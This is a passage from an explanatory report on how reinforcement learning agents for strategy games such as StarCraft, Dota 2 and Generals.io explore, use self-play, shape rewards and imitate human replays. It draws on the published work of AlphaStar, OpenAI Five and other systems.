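An agent can also explore by choosing a plan and following it for a while. The MicroRTS system of Leenders and colleagues does this with its 192 combinations of commands. During training, its strategist records wins and other results for each combination against each type of opponent. It then draws a random estimate of each combination's win rate from the range that is plausible given those results. A combination with few games has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high estimate and can be picked. The strategist picks the least-used combination among those whose estimates are close to the highest.

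With Thompson sampling, the agent does not have to find a long sequence of actions by accident, because one command covers many actions. But the method does not by itself give a poor strategy enough practice to become good, so the researchers reserved a fixed share of training games for commands that did not depend on the strategist's preferences. In the toy model, reserving 10 per cent of games for the air strategy would bring it level with the rush within 7,270 games, however small its initial share.

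The strategist still rarely used some commands. The ineffective order to go on the offensive earned the same results as the default order, so the strategist had no reason to prefer it. Late in training, it appeared in only 3 per cent of plans against one opponent. This left the system with few chances to detect and correct the problem.

The finished agent also played narrowly, building light units against nearly every opponent. Leenders and colleagues checked this choice by holding other commands fixed for whole games. Light armies had the highest win rate, or came within 2 percentage points of it, against every opponent except a program called CoacAI. Against CoacAI, ranged units won every game and heavy units won none, and the strategist had learned to switch to ranged units. On the one map tested, the agent's preference for light units therefore looks more like a sound choice than a failure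 to explore. But the result comes from a single training run, and the agent may have had more practice with light units than with the others.

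## How self-play limits the strategies an agent meets

In self-play, the opponent's choices determine what an agent learns to deal with. If no training opponent ever builds flying units, any money the agent spends on anti-air defences is wasted, so the agent learns to stop building them.

The lack of air defences makes flying units more valuable, because the first agent to build them would meet no resistance. An agent that explored well would discover this and start building them again, but if agents almost never assemble an air force, both sides could play without air units or air defences for the rest of training. Self-play can therefore cycle among the strategies an agent finds easily while leaving out the ones it does not find.

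### Cycling and forgetting

In the three-strategy game from the first section, rush beats economy in 90 per cent of games, economy beats defence in 70 per cent, and defence beats rush in 70 per cent. Suppose the first version of an agent always rushes, and each later version is the best response to the one before it.

| Version | Strategy | Win rate against the previous version | Win rate against the version before that |
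|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rush | – | – |
| 2 | Defence | 70% | – |
| 3 | Economy | 70% | 10% |
| 4 | Rush | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | Defence | 70% | 30% |
| 6 | Economy | 70% | 10% |

Version 4 plays exactly like version 1, and version 3 loses nine games out of ten to version 1. Yet every version beats its predecessor, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would wrongly conclude that the agent was steadily improving.

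Forgetting is a separate problem. While both sides play for economy, the agent gets no practice at stopping a rush, and each update changes parameters it used to do so. When rushes return, it may have to learn the defence again, even though an agent that can scout could, in principle, learn a good reply to all three strategies and pick the right one during the game.

### Averaging over past versions

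Fictitious self-play trains each new version against an even mixture of all earlier ones. In the three-strategy game, the first version rushes and the next four defend. By then defence makes up most of the history, so the next four versions play for economy, and the eight after that rush. (If two replies are equally good, the learner in this example keeps its current strategy.) Each spell of one strategy tends to last longer than the last spell of the same strategy, because a longer history takes more games to shift. The mixture of all versions settles down:

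| Versions so far | Rush | Economy | Defence | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 points |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 8 points |
| 100 | 25% | 16% | 59% | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 25.6% | 48.0% | 0.6 points |

The equilibrium mixture is 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture in fictitious self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The basic result also assumes a finite number of strategies and a true best response at every step.

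Only the mixture of versions converges. Version 1,000 still plays a single strategy, and an opponent who knows that strategy can beat it. To use the convergence result, a developer must either keep the old versions and draw one at random for each game, or train one network to reproduce their average behaviour.

The assumption of a true best response is hard to meet in StarCraft, where reinforcement learning returns only the best reply it has found. If the learner in the example could not find defence, it would rush every time. Adding more versions would leave the mixture 20 points exploitable, because averaging preserves strategies that some version has played but does not discover new ones.

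### AlphaStar's comparison

Vinyals and colleagues tested four ways of choosing AlphaStar's training opponents. One agent played only its current self, and another played all its past versions equally often. A third used prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks past versions more often if they still beat the agent. The fourth split its games evenly between its current self and past versions picked by the prioritised method.

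As in the test of action limits, the agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. They trained without exploiters for up to 10 billion steps. The researchers rated each agent in about 11,000 games against the same test opponents, which included 40 early agents from the full league and the 17 agents trained to follow human strategies. To estimate forgetting, the researchers took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

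| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Prioritised past versions and current self | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, a gap at which the stronger method wins about 52 games in 100. It also had by far the lowest minimum.

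An agent can have a high rating despite heavy forgetting because the rating reflects results against many opponents, while the minimum win rate reflects only the result against the worst one. Suppose one agent wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 18 opponents and 46 per cent against each of two others, for an average of 86 per cent. An agent that wins 71 per cent against each of the twenty has a lower average but a much higher minimum.

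Fictitious self-play is also slow because, as the list of past versions grows, the agent spends more of its games on opponents it already beats nearly every time and learns little from them. In ordinary self-play, the agent plays its current self, which is always an equal opponent. Adding self-play to the prioritised form raised the rating by 267 points and left the minimum win rate against past versions almost unchanged, so here the agent did not have to learn more slowly to keep beating them.

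The lowest win rate is a rough measure of forgetting because each agent played its own past versions, and those of the weakest agent were probably easy to beat. A minimum of 46 per cent could come from an old strategy that the agent can no longer counter, or from a recent version that is about as strong as the agent. The agent rated 1,540 also learned from human games, and the other three presumably did too. Self-play without human games might have led to an even narrower range of strategies.

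### Why cycles may matter less at high skill

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(v, w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v, w)}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

Here φ(v, w) measures how well agent v does against agent w, for example as its win rate minus 50 per cent. The function f gives each agent a rating, and c is a remainder in which every agent's gains and losses cancel out over all opponents.

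In the three-strategy game, f, each strategy's average advantage, is +6.7 points for rush, 0 for defence and −6.7 for economy. The remainder is an even game of rock-paper-scissors in which each winning match-up is worth 26.7 points. Rush against economy, for example, gives 50 + 13.3 + 26.7 = 90 per cent.

If a game had no cyclic part, any agent that beat the latest version would also do better against every other agent, and self-play would work well. In this example, the cyclic advantage of 26.7 points is larger than the largest rating difference, 13.3 points, so self-play keeps returning to the same strategies. If two agents' ratings differed by 40 points, the higher-rated one would win whatever their styles.

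Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a strategy can look inferior because no agent has yet learned the other strategies in its cycle. Agents that know only rush and economy have good reason to drop economy, because rush beats it. But once some agent learns defence, economy becomes the best reply to defence.

Researchers compared self-play with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents, in two games about dividing limited resources. The final self-play agent did worst in both. Some of its disadvantage came from discarding earlier versions. When the researchers counted every version self-play had produced, the gap shrank in one game, and in the other, Colonel Blotto, self-play slightly beat two of the three methods.

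### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that strategies beat one another in cycles most often at middling skill. Few strategies lose to everything and few are close to perfect, but there are many in between, each good against some and bad against others. If a game's strategies are arranged vertically by strength, and the width at each height shows how many of similar strength form these cycles, the shape resembles a spinning top.

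To measure the width, the researchers compute the equilibrium of a payoff matrix and group the strategies it uses into the top layer. They then remove those strategies and repeat the process with the rest. In the three-strategy game, the equilibrium uses all three, so they form a single layer. An agent that trains only against rush can improve its results by switching to defence, even though both strategies are in the same layer.

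Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the training opponents include a complete layer, any strategy that beats all of them belongs to a higher layer. This isn't guaranteed if the opponents cover only part of a layer. If the hypothesis is right, training needs the most variety at middling skill and less as the agents get stronger. An agent that starts from human games might skip some of that middle range.

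A second proof shows that very long cycles exist. Two players can use harmless moves early in a game to signal which strategy each is following. Each strategy can include a list of which opposing strategies to beat and which to lose to on purpose. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies is possible, including one very long cycle. A ten-minute game of StarCraft is estimated to allow at least 36,000 bits. These strategies are artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that people are unlikely to play them. The proof shows how complicated the game can be, but not at what skill level ordinary strategies form cycles.

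Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 programs for each of several small board games, such as Connect Four and 3×3 Go, and made some of the programs try to lose. Layers of similarly strong programs were largest in the middle of the strength range. The researchers then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a group with the weakest available program that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but groups above a certain size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest programs. Nobody knows how large a group StarCraft would need, because finding out exactly would require working through the whole game.

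Records of human games show a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess sites, where no layer was much larger than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The spinning-top shape may partly reflect how many strategies are sampled at each skill level. Czarnecki and colleagues also studied a random game in which each strategy has a random strength and each pair has a random advantage, so style matters equally at all levels. The game still looked like a spinning top because most strategies had middling strength. Human records could have the same bias if most players are average.

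It is uncertain whether the variety of strategies shrinks at the highest skill levels in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces without seeing each other's choices, the number of strategies at each level of strength kept growing as strength increased. A small version of poker seemed to behave the same way. StarCraft has both hidden information and simultaneous moves, so even excellent players may need to mix several strategies.

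The direct evidence on StarCraft comes from the AlphaStar league, which had a spinning-top shape. The narrow bottom is partly an effect of training, because the earliest agents were never trained against the later ones that had learned to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues expect that a fairer sample of weak strategies would produce a cone that is widest at the bottom.

### Two games in which the current self was enough

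Two 2026 results suggest that an agent can do well without a pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent against its current self, without a league or stored opponents. From April to June 2026, one frozen version of the agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts. One of the agent's accounts ranked first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped this period.

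The games also test how the agent holds up under repeated play, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches did not. One top human player won 65 of 249 games against the frozen agent, and another won 17 of 42. Both knew they were playing a bot. Together they won only three of 15 further games after the test period, so there is no sign that they had found a reliable counter. However, they may not have been looking for one, and nobody trained an exploiter against the agent.

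Straka and colleagues conclude that training against a population is not required in Generals.io at this scale. Their agent reached superhuman play without one, but they did not train a matching agent with a population for comparison. Their agent lost only one of 23 games against an earlier program that had used a pool of three models, and that loss was due to a connection failure. The two programs also differed in their networks, rewards and amount of training, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of the pool.

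Patwa's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* directly compares three kinds of training opponent in Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Each trained agent played 1,000 test games against three rule-based players. The table gives the results for the better of two learning algorithms. An average player would win 25 per cent of games.

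| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy program | Against a stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current self and saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The stronger program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training only against the stronger program gave the worst result, even against that program. Patwa suggests that the agent explored less because a predictable opponent kept leading games into the same few situations.

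The evidence against saved versions is weaker. With 1,000 test games per result, gaps of 1 to 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and each agent came from one training run. The other algorithm showed larger gaps in the same direction, from 4 to 6 points. But in current self-play, the agent learned from all four players' decisions. When saved versions filled some of the seats, the agent did not learn from their decisions, so it got fewer examples from the same number of games.

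The Generals.io and Big 2 studies do not contradict the AlphaStar comparison, in which self-play also earned a high rating. Neither study reported its agents' lowest win rates against their past versions, the measure on which AlphaStar's self-play did badly. Better evidence comes from earlier work, cited by Straka and colleagues, on small games with hidden information. Researchers could calculate exploitability in these games, and well-tuned policy-gradient learners matched or beat methods that build up a set of past opponents.

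### What differs from StarCraft

Generals.io has one kind of unit and no technology to research. Players choose when to expand, gather their army or attack, but every plan uses much the same skills. An agent that has neglected one plan therefore has less to relearn than a StarCraft agent that has stopped building air units. A public scoreboard also shows each player's total land and army, so an agent can often tell whether its opponent is expanding and respond during the game instead of guessing beforehand.

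Each game of Generals.io also starts on a new map, and each game of Big 2 starts with newly dealt cards, so even an agent playing against its current self meets varied positions. AlphaStar's comparison used a single map.

The amount of training may matter as well. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns. If its games averaged 388 turns, like the ranked human games that Straka and colleagues replayed, it played roughly 100 million games, about four times as many as TStarBot-X. More games give the agent more chances to meet and relearn a neglected strategy.

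The deployed agent also used a running average of its parameters, which was about 30 Elo points stronger than the latest version after six days of training. This average could retain some responses to opponents that the current policy no longer meets. At the averaging rate used, however, it mainly covers the last thousand of about 38,000 training iterations, so it would not retain much from early training. No experiment has separated these explanations. The convergence result for fictitious self-play does not cover Big 2, because the game has four players.

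### Holding a mixed strategy in one policy

Some self-play methods stabilise learning without storing past opponents. They regularise the policy by penalising it for becoming too certain or moving too far from a reference policy. In the three-strategy game, an entropy bonus of strength 0.05 creates a balance point at 30 per cent rush, 22 per cent economy and 48 per cent defence. With small enough updates, a learner that starts near this mixture spirals in towards it instead of circling. A best-responding opponent gains only 1.6 points against the mixture, and slowly reducing the bonus moves the mixture closer to the equilibrium. The latest policy plays the mixture, so the developer does not need to average over old versions.

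This approach has worked in Stratego, a bluffing game in which players see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used a regularised form of self-play and, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ranked third on the Gravon games site. Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues described in 2025, reached superhuman play with a single regularised learner and search during games.

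## How the reward decides which strategies get practised

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard published *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, which reports early results from agents learning the full game and compares two rewards. One was the result of the game, scored in the same way as AlphaStar's basic reward. The other was the game's running score, which rises as a player gathers resources and spends them on units, buildings and research.

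The agents played as Terran, whose main buildings can take off and fly. The most successful agent trained on game results lifted its buildings and kept them out of the enemy's reach, which made it hard for the opponent to win before time ran out. For an agent that could not win, a draw was the best result available. Most agents trained on the score kept their first workers mining and did little else. Mining raised the score steadily, and taking a worker away to build something slowed this increase at first.

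Neither reward led the agents to practise a plan for winning. An agent that never won had no wins to learn from, and agents rewarded for their score could raise it without winning.

### How a discount favours rushes

Even when only winning earns a reward, the timing of the win can matter. Many systems discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so a win after T steps is worth γᵀ at the start of the game. Discounting makes learning less noisy, because the agent gives less weight to distant events that its current action barely affects.

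Suppose a rush strategy ends the game at step 1,000 and wins 40 per cent of the time, while a slower strategy ends it at step 5,000 and wins 95 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Discount per step | Win at step 1,000 | Win at step 5,000 | Value of the rush | Value of the long game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.006 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
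| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the rush has an expected discounted return 23 times that of the long game, even though the rush loses most of the time. An agent that dropped the long game would be maximising its reward correctly, and better exploration would not change its choice.

If a loss counts as −1, a rush that wins only 40 per cent of games has a negative value, so the long game has the higher value. The bias towards rushing is still large, because a rush that wins 51 per cent has a higher value than a long game that wins 95 per cent. The discount also gives a losing agent a reason to stall, because a loss is worth −0.37 at step 1,000 but only −0.007 at step 5,000.

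AlphaStar's developers avoided rewarding early wins more than late ones by using the match result without discounting it.

The best evidence on discounts in a long game comes from OpenAI Five, an agent for Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base, and each player controls one powerful character, called a hero. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its discount in terms of a time horizon:

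$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. The researchers took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several other horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest ones tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. The experiment measured only strength, so it does not show whether the agents also changed their strategies.

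A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win that far away is worth less than a millionth of its full value. Early in the game, the agent therefore learned almost entirely from rewards for intermediate events.

### Shaping that preserves the best strategy

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate events to the reward for winning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer chooses a potential φ, a function that gives each situation a number, such as the size of the player's lead. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the shaped reward is

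$$r_{\text{shaped}}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where r is the original reward. Whatever potential the designer picks, a policy that is optimal under the original reward is also optimal under the shaped one, and the reverse.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over a game of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$$

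All the terms in between cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the game, the shaping terms sum to −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. Every strategy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the strategies' order stays the same. For the same reason, this shaping leaves the best responses and equilibria of a payoff matrix unchanged.

Suppose a second base has a potential of 0.2 and there is no discount. The agent gains 0.2 when it finishes the base and loses 0.2 when the enemy destroys the base or the game ends. Building and losing ten bases therefore adds nothing to its total reward.

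Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that break the rule. In one, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Potential-based shaping can still change what an agent tries first. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* studies learners that estimate how good each action is in each situation. Giving such a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as leaving those rewards out and adding the potential to its starting estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which situations are promising, which experience can later correct.

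In policy gradient methods, shaping changes the total reward from step t onwards by −φ(s_t), whichever action the agent takes next. If the agent learns from complete games, shaping therefore changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Most working systems, however, judge an action partly by a learned prediction of the result. While that prediction is poor, a good potential can guide the agent towards useful actions.

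This also limits what safe shaping can do for exploration. In the toy model from the section on trial and error, the agent drops an air strategy because the strategy at first loses more often than a rush. Potential-based shaping would add reward for building air units and subtract the same amount by the end of the game. The air strategy would still have the lower total, so the agent would still drop it. Once the agent can judge a losing strategy's results, it will keep practising that strategy only if the reward favours it, which means breaking the rule for a time.

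### What shaping did in Generals.io

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* describes an agent with a potential of this form. The potential compares the two players' land, armies and castles (cells that produce troops), weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each comparison uses the logarithm of the ratio between the players, so a given lead counts the same whichever player has it.

Without reward shaping, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it put more effort into building a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

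A later experiment suggests that part of this gap comes from short training. Straka and colleagues trained four agents with shaping and four with only the win-loss reward. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average, or wins in about 70 per cent of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63 per cent, and the best unshaped agent was rated higher than two of the four shaped ones.

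Their final agent learned from wins and losses alone, on roughly ten times as much experience, and became the superhuman player described in the previous section. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for that long. The ratings also don't show whether the two groups came to play alike, since agents of equal strength might still differ in how often they attack early or invest in castles.

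The over-aggressive agent shows that a plain reward for winning can bias an agent towards whatever wins soonest against other beginners. If longer training removes that bias, the narrow early play was a stage in learning. Shaping may then have saved training time without adding any strategy that the agent could not have found without it.

### What OpenAI Five practised

OpenAI Five's rewards do not meet the condition for safe shaping, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. Each hero received 5 points for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, and lost 1 point for dying. An agent kept the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, whereas potential-based shaping would have subtracted it.

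The researchers reduced the distortion in two ways. They subtracted the other team's average reward, so the two teams could not both profit from the same exchange. They also cut every reward except the one for winning by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and collect more rewards late in the game. A barracks destroyed after half an hour was worth 1.3 points instead of 6.

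An agent could still become more likely to win without earning more shaped reward. In a debugging accident, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of games against the original, although its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe the unchanged reward is why training had not produced the improvement.

The parameters were left over from an earlier attempt to diversify the agent's play. The researchers had varied how much of each hero's reward the whole team shared, hoping to see both selfish and selfless styles. They soon dropped this because it did not seem to help.

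They also trained an agent on wins and losses alone, in a smaller experiment with a horizon of one hour. It learned much more slowly, but it consistently beat a hand-written program. It seemed less effective early in the game and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. One would expect skill to appear there first, since the only reward comes when the game is over. But the two agents also had different horizons, so the change in reward may not explain all of the difference.

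Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style. Early versions preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and could not recover if they fell behind. Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when behind, but they still relied heavily on group battles. No comparable full-length run without shaping exists, so it is hard to say how much of that preference came from the rewards and how much from how effective group battles are.

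### Getting agents to try what they avoid

DeepMind used incentives more directly in the AlphaStar league of January 2019, where it gave each agent its own objective and adjusted that objective during training. An agent might have to beat a particular rival, or beat a range of opponents while building more of a particular unit. The later version of AlphaStar instead gave agents a pseudo-reward for following strategies from human games. Other researchers have rewarded agents for differing from one another.

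The unit-building incentives gave some agents a reason to practise with units they might otherwise have dropped. DeepMind then selected the agents it used from the league's equilibrium mixture, which depended on match results, so an agent that built its assigned unit but kept losing would have been excluded. DeepMind did not publish a comparison with a league without these incentives, so their effect on the range of strategies is unknown.

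Early in training, OpenAI Five learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that stays in one place on the map and rewards the team that kills it. The heroes were too weak to fight Roshan at that stage, and by the time they were strong enough, the agent had stopped trying. The researchers responded by giving Roshan random health in each training game, anywhere from zero to the normal value. Even weak heroes could kill it in some games, so the agent could learn the value of killing Roshan before it had the skill to do so at normal health. Gaining the Aegis, the main prize for killing Roshan, also earned each hero 5 points before scaling, as much as a win.

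Another intervention had less effect. The agents tended to move as a group of five along one of the map's three lanes, which gave quick rewards but left the resources in the other lanes untouched. The researchers assigned each hero to randomly chosen lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. An agent trained without this rule did almost as well, and they concluded that the rule may not have been necessary. They reported no such test for the Roshan change, so the evidence for it is their account of how the agent behaved.

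The same problem appeared when the researchers gave the agent new actions partway through training. It sometimes learned never to use a new action because it missed the few situations in which the action helped, so it also failed to learn the parts of the game that depended on that action.

### Changing what units cost

A designer can also change the game instead of the reward. In *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Winter (2021) did this with CodeCraft, a small strategy game in which players gather minerals and build armed drones. Drones differ in size and in parts, such as missiles, shields, engines and storage. Agents that trained only on the normal game often got stuck with a poor mix of drones or overly defensive play.

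Winter's method adjusts the cost of drones automatically. If agents build many drones with a certain part, that part becomes more expensive, and parts they neglect become cheaper. A second adjustment, which grows stronger during training, pulls all costs back towards normal. The agent sees the current costs, so it can learn to build a drone when it is cheap without assuming it will always be cheap.

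In a comparison with eight runs per setting, agents trained this way built a wider range of drones during training and performed much better. The improvement was small against weak opponents but large against an older agent whose mix of drones countered the mix that agents trained at normal costs had settled on. This is better evidence than a higher average score would be, because it links the narrow choice of units to a specific weakness.

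Random costs did not work as well. Winter tried one scheme that varied costs regardless of what the agents were building, but the agents still settled on a few drone types and seemed to perform even worse than those trained at normal costs. Winter says a better-tuned version might succeed. Making each player's large starting drone easier to destroy early in training also hurt performance when combined with the other variations.

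Even with balanced costs, nearly all the final agents attacked immediately, mostly with fast drones, and invested little in their economies. Winter suggests that training may have missed slower strategies, or that they may be weak in CodeCraft.

The reward is another possible cause. Winter used a discount factor of 0.999 with six decisions a second, so a win after one minute was worth 0.70 and a win after five minutes only 0.17. The shaped reward was the change in a player's share of all drones, measured by cost. This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks the factor γ in front of φ(s′). Omitting that factor adds a small reward for every step spent ahead, which makes an early lead worth more than a late one. Winter did not test other discount factors. An agent trained only on winning was weaker, but that test does not separate the effect of the discount from the strength of early attacks.

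### Whose strategy does the agent learn?

The main objection to these incentives is that they put the designer's strategy into the agent. If a designer rewards the agent for building castles or air units and it then builds them, we learn little about whether they are any good. The reply is that the incentive only gets the agent to try a strategy, and that after practising it, the agent keeps it only if it wins games.

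In the toy model, this depends on whether the incentive ends. Suppose the agent earns a bonus worth 0.4 of a win for each air game until it has played 1,000 of them. If air starts at 10 per cent of games, the agent reaches that limit after about 4,800 games in total, and by then it plays air 71 per cent of the time. Without the bonus, it needed 124,000 games to get back to 10 per cent. Air now wins more often than the rush, so the agent keeps playing it after the bonus stops.

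Now suppose air never wins more than 50 per cent of its games, so the rush, at 60 per cent, is the better strategy. After the same 1,000 practice games, the agent plays air 49 per cent of the time. If the bonus then stops, air falls back to 10 per cent within about 6,600 games. If the bonus continues, the average reward is 0.9 for an air game and 0.6 for a rush game, so the agent settles on the worse strategy.

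In CodeCraft, the costs returned to normal by the end of training, and the agents specialised again. This and their better record against the opponent with the counter support the defence of temporary incentives. OpenAI Five kept its shaped rewards throughout, and the accident with the 128 parameters shows that training with those rewards could fail to find a change that won more games.

A temporary incentive can still have a lasting effect, because the agents' opponents learn from it too. If most of a league practises air units for a while, its members also learn to defend against them, and a strategy that would have worked against unprepared opponents may then look weak. In DeepMind's January 2019 league, early agents favoured rushes with Photon Cannons (gun towers) or Dark Templar (invisible fighters). As training continued, the agents gave up these risky attacks for other plans, including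 one that built extra workers to strengthen the economy. The reward for winning did eliminate strategies there, but only according to how they performed against the opponents in the league at the time.

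## Using human games to keep more strategies in play, and learning without them

A designer who wants an agent to practise neglected strategies can take them from recordings of human games, which contain thousands of complete plans, from the first worker to the final attack. AlphaStar's developers used such recordings to give the agent its starting skills, penalise it for drifting away from those skills, and reward it for following particular human strategies.

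### Starting from a network that imitates people

Vinyals and colleagues began with 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22 per cent. For each race, they trained a network to predict the human player's next action from what that player had seen so far. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by highly rated players. In Protoss against Protoss, this further training raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87 to 96 per cent. Before any reinforcement learning, the three networks had an average rating above 84 per cent of human players.

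Imitation makes long sequences of decisions, such as the ten-step plan in the earlier calculation, far more likely. A network trained on many games in which players upgrade to a Lair will try the upgrade at roughly the right time, so the agent can learn what a Lair is useful for.

A network learning from replays can still miss rare decisions, because a player performs thousands of routine actions in a game and may order a Lair only once. Han and colleagues' network beat the elite opponent in 68 per cent of games when it learned from the replays as they were. They then reduced the weight of routine actions, such as waiting, and gave up to ten times as much weight to any action that occurred less than once per game on average. The win rate rose to 85 per cent.

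A high win rate does not require many replays. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a StarCraft II agent that plays Terran. A network trained on 4,638 replays reached a peak win rate slightly above 70 per cent against the elite opponent, about the same as one trained on 105,034. The comparison does not show how many rare strategies each network learned, and a smaller set of replays probably contains fewer of them.

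To check whether their final imitating network played in as varied a way as the people it had learned from, the same researchers compared 400 games it played against itself with 400 human games on the same map. The numbers of bases, workers and barracks varied similarly in both sets, as did the share of basic infantry among the units. The network had clearly not settled on a single opening, though it could still have combined these choices differently from people.

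### A penalty for leaving human play

Once reinforcement learning begins, an agent can abandon human strategies for the same reason it abandons its own: they lose while it is still bad at them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the imitating network and penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from the copy's. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

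$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

Here π_human is the frozen network and π_θ is the agent. Suppose at some moment the frozen network would choose an air building 20 per cent of the time and a ground building 80 per cent. If the agent does the same, the divergence is zero. If its probability of choosing the air building falls to 2 per cent, the divergence is 0.30, and at 0.1 per cent it is 0.88. The divergence grows without limit as the agent's probability of doing something that people do approaches zero.

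The penalty for adding something new is smaller. An agent that gives 10 per cent of its probability to an action people never take, and shrinks the rest in proportion, has a divergence of 0.11. This asymmetry depends on putting the human policy first in the formula, as Han and colleagues do with the reference policies in their penalties. If the order were reversed, the penalty would be very large for taking an action to which the frozen network gives almost no probability.

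The toy model from the section on trial and error, in which an air strategy needs practice before it overtakes a rush, shows the benefit and the price. With a KL penalty of strength β, the gradient becomes

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q - 0.60) + \beta\,(p_0 - p)$$

where p is the agent's share of air games, q is the air strategy's current win rate, and p₀ is its share in human play. The first term almost disappears when the agent rarely plays air, but the new term does not.

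If air makes up 10 per cent of human games, the agent starts by playing it that often, and β is 0.1, air's share of the agent's games falls to 3.4 per cent and recovers after about 22,000 games. Without the penalty, it fell to 0.7 per cent and took 124,000 games to recover. But the penalty also keeps the fully trained agent from playing air more than 47 per cent of the time, so it wins 67 per cent of its games, whereas always playing air would win 75 per cent.

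### Rewards for following a human strategy

AlphaStar's developers also extracted a summary of each player's strategy from the replays, called the strategy statistic z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player built them, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. The imitating network received z as an extra input, so it learned what people do when following a particular strategy. The researchers left z blank in 10 per cent of cases so that the network could also play without being given a strategy.

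During reinforcement learning, a main agent sometimes received a z from a random human game, along with pseudo-rewards for following it. At other times it chose its own strategy. The pseudo-reward for the build order depends on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. Consider two short Zerg openings:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
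| Human game | Drone | Overlord | Drone | Hatchery | Spawning Pool |
| Agent | Drone | Overlord | Spawning Pool | Drone | Hatchery |

A Drone is a worker, an Overlord lets the player support more units, and a Spawning Pool unlocks Zerglings. The agent has built its Spawning Pool too early. Deleting the Pool from third place and inserting it at the end gives the human order, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing the lists place by place would instead count three errors.

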